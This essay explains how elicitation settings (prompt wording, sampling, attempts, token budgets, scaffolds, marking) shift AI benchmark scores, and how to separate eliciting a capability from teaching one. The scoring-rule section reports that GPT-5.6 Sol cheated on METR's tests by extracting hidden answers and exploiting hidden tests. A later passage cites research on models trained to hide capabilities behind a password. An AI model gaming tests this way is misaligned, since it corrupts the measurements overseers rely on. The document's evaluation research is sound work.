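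The existing evidence slightly favours the contingent world. A weaker second component in Epoch's data separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but poor at vision and mathematics, from those with the opposite profile. The models at one end are all versions of Claude, which fits its developer Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch calls this weak evidence because the component is only borderline significant. It suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and testing whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

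## The elicitation regime and how far it moves the result

In a statistical model, the effect of the elicitation regime can be a single number, $r$. In practice, a regime is a list of settings, and each of them can move a score for its own reasons:

$$R = (w, s, k, B, H, m)$$

Here $w$ is the wording and format of the prompt, $s$ the sampling rule, $k$ the number of attempts, $B$ the computing budget, $H$ the harness with its tools, and $m$ the marking rule. Let $V(M, Q, R)$ be the average score that model $M$ would get on task set $Q$ under regime $R$ if the tester repeated the test endlessly. When the score is a success rate, $V$ is the model's regime-relative capability, and a single test only estimates it. The *elicitation gap* is the distance between the observed score and the model's best-regime capability over a set of regimes $\mathcal{R}$:

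$$\text{elicitation gap} = \max_{R' \in \mathcal{R}} V(M, Q, R') - \text{observed score}$$

With five options for each of the six settings there would be 15,625 regimes, so nobody tries more than a few. Experimenters usually change one setting and keep the model, tasks and other settings fixed. The effect may differ when those other settings change, as Astra's results showed. Further training could be a seventh setting, but it changes $M$ itself.

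### Wording and format

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the whole text of the prompt, including punctuation and spacing, so two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead to different answers.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much prompt format affects results. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, which differ only in features such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with models such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B on one task it was 76. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the result would reverse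 by at least as much in another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects performance, using 20 models, 39 tasks and thousands of paraphrases. In one case, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%. So whether a prompt is good may depend on the model.

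More recent models show the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the few-shot examples in the prompt, testing 30 options that included commas, hashes and line breaks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could rank any of the models first by choosing the character.

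They also report a gap of 45.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". This gap overstates how much the choice of character usually matters. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the score with "?" is about four standard deviations below the average and alone accounts for over half of the variance. The gap between the best and worst scores depends only on the two most extreme results, so trying more characters can widen it but never narrow it.

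In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the marking. Automatic markers often look for an answer in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the option labels. If a reworded prompt leads the model to give the right answer in another form, such a marker counts it as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt. Where they could, they marked the results both with the usual rules and with a second language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

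On ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points with the usual scoring rules to half a point with the judge. The same change raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. The scoring method probably also explains part of the earlier findings, since Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks.

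It doesn't explain everything. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ranking correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50 even with the judge. Human graders who marked a sample of Gemma-2's answers gave the same verdict under all 12 prompts for only 52% of these questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Wording probably matters most on questions a model can only just answer, where a slight change in the prompt is enough to alter the result.

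### Sampling

Most sampling rules have a setting named *temperature*, which controls how much the choice of token favours the likeliest ones. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the chance of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers a sum correctly with probability 0.7 and gives each of three wrong answers with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 94% of the time, and at 2 only 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which here is the right one. But if the right answer had a probability of 0.3 and a single wrong answer had 0.7, the model would be wrong every time at a temperature near zero. The best temperature therefore depends on the questions.

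At any temperature well above zero, identical runs give different results. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy, includes repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the same settings. Taking the best of three runs on each task, as judged by the answer key, raised the average score by 4.5 points. Using a higher level of reasoning effort changed results on individual tasks no more than repeating a run did. A tester who had run each setting once could easily have mistaken luck for an effect of reasoning effort.

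### Number of attempts

If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A success rate of 1% per attempt becomes 63% at $k = 100$. The same formula gives a model that guesses at random among four options a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

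Testers don't know $p$, so they run the model $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes, $c$. Putting $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual estimator avoids this:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $n$ without replacement are all failures. With one success in ten runs, a random draw of five includes the success half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 0.1 into the first formula would give 41%.

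The estimate also has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Suppose a model solves one task half the time and another never. Its average success rate is 25%, and applying the formula to that average gives a pass@4 of 68%. The correct figure is 47%, because extra attempts don't help on the second task.

The number of attempts needs a limit, because pass@*k* approaches 100% as *k* grows for any task the model has a nonzero chance of solving. With ordinary sampling that chance is almost never zero, so even UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, would pass nearly every test given unlimited attempts.

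It also matters whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked, so a 1% success rate may be enough, as long as the failures don't set off an alarm. A patient given a hundred different diagnoses, one of them correct, is not much better off. In the *InfoOrgBench* experiment, the gain of 4.5 points required the answer key. When the experimenters combined the three runs without it, the average changed by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another, at three times the cost.

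The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of telling a model whether its answer is right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one scaffold and ten runs per task. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved.

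On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems in real software, it raised the rate by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

Even the runs without feedback got some help from the answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

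### Token budget

An agent uses tokens to read its instructions and the results of its actions, to reason, and to write commands. When it reaches its token limit, the harness stops it, and the marker usually records a failure. The score does not distinguish this from a failure by a model that found no way to approach the task.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual for hacking tasks. In AISI's part, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, and the harness condensed old material so the model could keep working. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million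 to 50 million tokens. The sample was too small to give precise success rates, but a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do any of those tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, explains why a fixed budget has this effect. The fewest tokens that any model needed to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This particularly affects time horizons, which depend on how a model does on long tasks. AISI defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than usual. For the best models, it estimates this horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

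The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. According to AISI, the longest task in its suite of short hacking tasks takes a person 12 hours, so the figure seems to be longer than any task the models attempted. One individual model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

Outside hacking, the effect varies a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget for each of their benchmarks with a larger one:

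| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

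Budgets can still matter for software, despite the small gains in the first two rows. The usual budgets there are already large, and the experiment less than doubled them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference, at least with this scaffold.

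The two large gains also warrant some caution. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget also allowed more submissions, and any correct one counted, so some of the 11.9 points come from extra attempts rather than longer reasoning.

A tester with a fixed budget can also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for Humanity's Last Exam among ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 60.6%, compared with 41.7% for a single long attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 70.1% and 67.3%. A short attempt is enough to answer an exam question, but a coding agent has to understand a large program before it can fix anything, so it gains little from starting over.

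### Tools and scaffold

The scaffold determines what a model sees and what it can do. In Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold moved the score by 36 points at maximum effort. This is about as clean a comparison as testers can make, because the model, the games and the effort setting stayed the same. A new scaffold often changes several settings at once. For example, an agent program that has copies of a model work on parts of a problem and learn from their mistakes also uses far more computing, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement comes from the program's design.

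A faulty scaffold can make a model look much worse than it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines that sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. For instance, a bug may cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked when it still has plenty of tokens left. *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. *Tradeoffs* are failures for which any fix would worsen performance on other tasks. For example, making an agent check every step reduces mistakes on delicate tasks but may use up its tokens on long ones.

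METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet tested whether failures fall into these groups. But if tradeoffs are common, no scaffold will be best for every task, so a model's best benchmark score with any single scaffold will be lower than the score it could get using the best scaffold for each task.

The guidelines recommend that testers correct spurious failures, and they allow testers to do this by counting the run as a success. The score then depends on the tester's view of what the model would have done without the bug.

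### Scoring rule

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on marking alone. METR's time horizon for a model is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent harness. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment, or use of methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

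METR had one set of runs and marked it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The test contains few tasks long enough to support the higher estimates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

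How cheating is scored slightly changes what the result measures. Counting it as failure measures how often Sol delivers an honest solution. Counting it as success measures how often Sol gets past the marker, which takes skill, but not the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving out the runs where Sol cheats is closest to Harding and Sharadin's protocol, which discards outputs that aren't attempts at the task.

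If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, leaving out the runs in which it cheated removes what would have been failures and makes the horizon too long. If it often cheated on tasks it could have solved, METR's standard method makes the horizon too short. We can't tell from the scores which happened. METR could learn more by fixing the bugs and running the same tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the wording might change the horizon even under the same marking rule.

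METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

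### Elicitation measured in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test are hard to compare, so it is hard to say which change of regime matters more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of some improvement, such as a better prompt. If a model without the improvement would need training compute $C'$ to reach the same score, then

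$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, suppose a benchmark score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, gaining 20 points for each tenfold increase. A better prompt that adds 10 points then raises the score as much as multiplying the training compute by $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2.

Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own. They looked through published results for cases in which a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Many of the estimates are lower bounds of this kind:

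| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

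Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together indicate the typical size of the benefit. A gain of 20 on an arithmetic test doesn't make a model as useful as one with 20 times the training, because a calculator helps with sums, while more training tends to help with almost everything.

Epoch AI's later paper, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), estimates the gain from early reasoning models, which have further training in working through a problem before they answer. Measured by how much more initial training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the gain is roughly tenfold on three tests of science and mathematics. This isn't purely an effect of the regime, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in its weights as well as in how much it writes before answering. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation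 experiments* gives a range of five to twenty times for elicitation techniques. That range is close to the main finding of Davidson and colleagues and may well come from it, so it adds little independent support.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

If better models were less sensitive to the regime, much of this would gradually stop mattering. Most of the evidence on wording, though not all, suggests that they are less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that larger models within a series are less sensitive to the prompt, and that models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than the same models before that training. Adding a single worked example also reduces the sensitivity a good deal. Jo and Wilson similarly found that rewording affected GPT-4.1 less than it affected their small open models.

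Sclar and colleagues, however, found that larger models were still sensitive to prompt format, and Su and colleagues found no improvement from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 to the 70-billion-weight version. On one test of common sense, the larger version's score varied by 40 points and the smaller's by 29. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes language models as highly sensitive to wording, but some of the largest gaps it cites come from models that are several years old, such as Llama-2. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which compares four models across seven tasks and five prompt formats, reports that sensitivity differs sharply between models, so a general trend would be a poor guide to any particular one.

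McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts generally helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. These trends are rough because they come from only six models, but they are easy to explain, since a model that usually succeeds on its first try has little to gain from a second.

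By contrast, AISI found that newer models gained more from large token budgets on hacking tasks, apparently because older ones lost track of what they were doing and wasted the extra tokens. This difference changes estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the year before AISI's July post, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the hard tasks, and did so more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens.

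Both patterns make sense if settings matter most for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Changing them makes little difference on tasks the model almost always completes or has no chance of completing. As models get better, the tasks at the edge become longer, and results on longer tasks depend more on the budget, the scaffold and the marking rule than on the wording of the question. A setting can also stop mattering on a particular test once a model is good enough. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of short hacking tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could hardly have raised their scores there.

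## Bringing out an existing capability versus teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can change a score more than any prompt or token budget, but a high score afterwards may reveal little about what the model could do before. With enough examples and compute, a developer can train a large network to do most tasks that have clear right answers. Success after training is therefore evidence of an earlier capability only if the training added little.

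Suppose two language models both do badly on a multiple-choice chemistry test. Model A tends to respond to a question by writing another question, because its developer has trained it only to continue text. After fine-tuning on 50 questions with their answers, it gets nearly all new questions right. Model B needs a million to do as well. The natural interpretation is that A already had the chemistry knowledge and only had to learn what the tester wanted (*eliciting*), while B had to learn the chemistry as well (*teaching*). The original test could not distinguish the two models because their scores were the same.

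Fine-tuning changes the weights, so A's later success strictly belongs to a different model. Harding and Sharadin accept this, since they see no difference in kind between tuning an old network and training a new one from the old one's weights. They still treat the success as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the training before it. They suggest that a little fine-tuning could even replace a long search for the right prompt, and that the amount of compute it takes might indicate how hard the capability is to elicit. This reasoning requires a measure of how much the fine-tuning added, and compute is only one such measure.

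### Examples, computing, weights or information

The number of training examples is the easiest measure to use, and it correctly separates A from B, but examples differ in size. Fifty multiple-choice answers are only fifty letters, while fifty worked solutions of several pages each could teach a fair amount of chemistry. The count also depends on when the tester stops training. A would have learned what it needed from the first 50 questions even if it had been trained on a million.

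A tester can compare the amount of computing used with the amount used in the original training. But that amount doesn't show how much the model learned. A tester could run A through the same 50 questions thousands of times, or train it to memorise random answers, and use as much computing as B's whole chemistry course without teaching it any chemistry.

Simply counting the weights changed is no better, because ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight even when there is almost nothing to learn. The count is more useful if the tester limits how many weights can change and finds the smallest number that is enough.

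We want to know how much new information the training data gave the model. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so 50 answers contain at most 100 bits. If A can afterwards answer questions about tens of thousands of separate facts, those 100 bits can't have supplied them. This argument is much firmer than pointing out that 50 is a small number, and it can be made precise.

### Counting the bits that training adds

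*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity that a tester can calculate from ordinary training records. The calculation starts with the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right answer for each training example. Encoding that answer takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.01.

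To see why this counts as information, imagine that Alice has the chemistry questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so that likely answers take few bits. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the number of bits she has sent is

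$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ the loss in bits. MDL stands for *minimum description length*.

Some of those bits teach the model nothing. If a question is ambiguous, its answer will surprise even the finished model. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what it would cost to send $n$ new answers using the finished model, whose average cost on test questions is $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$. The remainder is the *excess description length*:

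$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

For each example, EDL measures how much worse the model did when it first saw that example than the finished model does on new examples, then adds up these differences.

Suppose the number of bits needed to encode each answer using model A falls steadily from 2 to almost zero over its 50 questions. The average is 1 bit, so EDL is about 50 bits. If the tester continues to a million questions, the total barely changes because the later answers take almost no bits. If the answers are random, a model may memorise all of them, but each still takes 2 bits when it first appears, and so does each answer in the test. EDL is then zero on average, however much computing the memorisation took.

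### A toy model of teaching

Donoway and colleagues also work through a simple case that fits model B. The subject consists of $K$ separate facts. Each training question concerns one fact chosen at random, and the model permanently learns each fact the first time it appears. An answer takes $L_{\text{low}}$ bits to encode if it depends on a learned fact, and $\Delta$ bits more if it depends on an unlearned one.

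After $n$ questions, the share of facts the model has not yet seen is about $e^{-n/K}$. It has paid the extra $\Delta$ once for each fact it has seen, so

$$\text{MDL} \approx n L_{\text{low}} + K\Delta\left(1 - e^{-n/K}\right)$$

The finished model pays the extra cost on the share of test questions that involve facts it never saw:

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx L_{\text{low}} + \Delta e^{-n/K}$$

Multiplying the second by $n$ and subtracting gives

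$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100,000 facts and $\Delta$ = 2 bits, the figures are:

| Training questions | Facts known | EDL (bits) | EDL per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 900 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 39% | 18,000 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 52,800 | 0.53 |
| 179,000 | 83% | 106,800 | 0.60 |
| 500,000 | 99% | 191,900 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | almost all | 199,900 | 0.20 |

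The last column rises and then falls. At first the model learns something from nearly every question, but the same fact rarely comes up in the test, so little of what it learns helps. As it learns more facts, each question helps more, until most questions only repeat facts it already knows. Donoway and colleagues describe the peak as close to full coverage. In this example it comes much earlier, since seeing every fact at least once would take about 1.2 million questions.

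By the end, Model B has absorbed about 200,000 bits, compared with A's 50. B used 20,000 times as many examples as A but absorbed only 4,000 times as many bits, because many of its questions were repeats.

Eliciting takes so few bits because a single example can show what kind of answer the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If eight ways of responding are equally likely and one example rules out seven of them, that removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the whole task. This makes every later answer easier to predict, although the example can't add more to EDL than the number of bits needed to encode its own answer.

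### Signs of eliciting and teaching

A tester can therefore look for several differences. One involves LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning if the adapter is too small for what the model has to learn.

| | Eliciting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
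| EDL per example as the training set grows | Falls from the start | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | Small | Large |
| Bits per trained weight at which an adapter falls behind | About 0.01 to 0.1 | Above 1 |

The thresholds in the last row summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, among others. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts the thresholds. *Bits That Count* likewise finds that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance.

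The most persuasive result comes from an experiment in which the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators. A task that had shown signs of teaching a new capability then showed signs of eliciting an existing one, and the information needed for the task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers knew the model already had the skill because they had taught it, just as Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, knew which capabilities their models had because they had trained them to hide those capabilities behind a password.

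EDL depends on how the model is trained. If A learned at a tenth of the speed, so that the number of bits needed to encode each answer took 500 questions to fall, its EDL would be about 500 bits. That is still far below B's total, but it would be a mistake to compare the EDLs of two models trained with different settings. EDL also includes whatever the model learns about the format of an answer, which can add an early burst of bits unrelated to chemistry. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

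EDL averages over the test questions, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about dangerous skills. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to make one particular poison, and this saves 2 bits on the one test question in a thousand that involves it. The average saving is 0.002 bits per question, which looks like almost no learning. A tester would need a separate test on that subject to notice the new skill.

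The definition also counts only information from the answers. Bob has the questions from the start, so EDL leaves out anything he and the model can learn from them. This hardly matters for short questions, but if each one came with a page from a textbook, the training could teach much more than EDL records. The theory so far covers only training on examples with given answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

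The post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on its own predictions, after making its judgements of different answers to the same problem consistent with each other. This did almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, both at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and at judging which replies people would prefer. Since nobody supplied the right answers, the knowledge behind the improvement must have been largely in the model already. The method did less well on questions about common misconceptions, where a model can be consistently wrong, and the post reports significantly worse results in more realistic settings.

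### How few weights are enough

If eliciting adds only a few bits, a handful of weights should have room for them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by choosing weights at random, training only those, and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. The measure is the share of the improvement that the restricted training recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with few weights trained} - \text{score before}}{\text{score with all weights trained} - \text{score before}}$$

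If a model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, restricted training that gets it to 55% has recovered half the gap.

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained weights increased, recovery followed a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. This held across model sizes and families, several kinds of task, and reasoning models. These numbers are upper limits on how many weights are needed, because the weights were chosen at random and a better choice might require fewer.

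*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much information a weight can store by training models on random text, which they can predict only by memorizing it. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight, close to an earlier estimate of 3.6 for models trained from scratch. If that figure also holds when only a few scattered weights are trained, 100 weights can store about 400 bits. That is more than enough for model A's 50 bits but far too little for model B's 200,000, so recovering half the gap with so few weights is strong evidence of eliciting.

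The 95% figure is weaker evidence. Ten thousand weights could hold about 40,000 bits, which is enough for 20,000 of the chemistry facts in the toy model. They may have absorbed much less, but we can't tell from the number of weights alone. Recovering half the gap could also mean less than it seems to if the model originally lost many marks by answering in the wrong format. A few weights might then have fixed only the format.

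### Whether reinforcement learning adds capability

Researchers disagree about the same question in the case of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to train models for mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it can only build on the ones it finds itself.

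Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights on six benchmarks, ranging from school to olympiad level. They also tested programming and mathematics problems with pictures. For those two kinds of task, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so "base model" there means only the model before reinforcement learning. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, which if anything lowered their scores.

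With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. One trained model started nearly 30 points ahead and still lost its lead. In a training run that Yue and colleagues did themselves, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

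A made-up case shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5% chance on every problem. Training raises the chance to 90% on four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. From the pass@k formula:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | almost 100% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and doesn't give it new ways to reason. Other evidence supports this. On a competition exam, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

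They contrast this with *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model no matter how many attempts they allowed. The difference may be due to how much information each method provides. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, and only about 0.01 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries. A worked solution of several thousand tokens can carry far more. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that small adapters have enough capacity for reinforcement learning because each attempt provides so few bits. But a million verdicts could in principle supply more than the 200,000 bits that model B needed.

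One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. Answers on the AIME24 competition exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME24 they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two models are nearly level on that exam by this measure. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

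A second objection is that "can" implies reliable success. Susie isn't able to hit the bullseye just because one of her next 256 darts will land there. On this view, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can't yet solve it, and training that raises the rate to 90% gives it a new ability. I think this is right about the word, but the finding that the base model was already very close still holds. Going from a 1 in 256 chance to near certainty requires a gain of $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits. UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, would be about 166 bits short of a particular ten-token answer.

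The finding may also depend on how the models were trained. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues usually sampled eight answers per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that any of the eight is right is 0.8%, so training almost never has a correct answer to reinforce. Sampling 32 answers helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. They leave open whether much more training would change the result, and note that reinforcement learning has found new strategies in games such as Go.

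*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum. Starting with easier problems could help. If the base model gets each step of a two-step problem right once in a thousand attempts, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million. If the developer trains the model on each step separately until it succeeds 90% of the time, it should solve the whole problem on 81% of its first attempts, provided the steps don't interfere.

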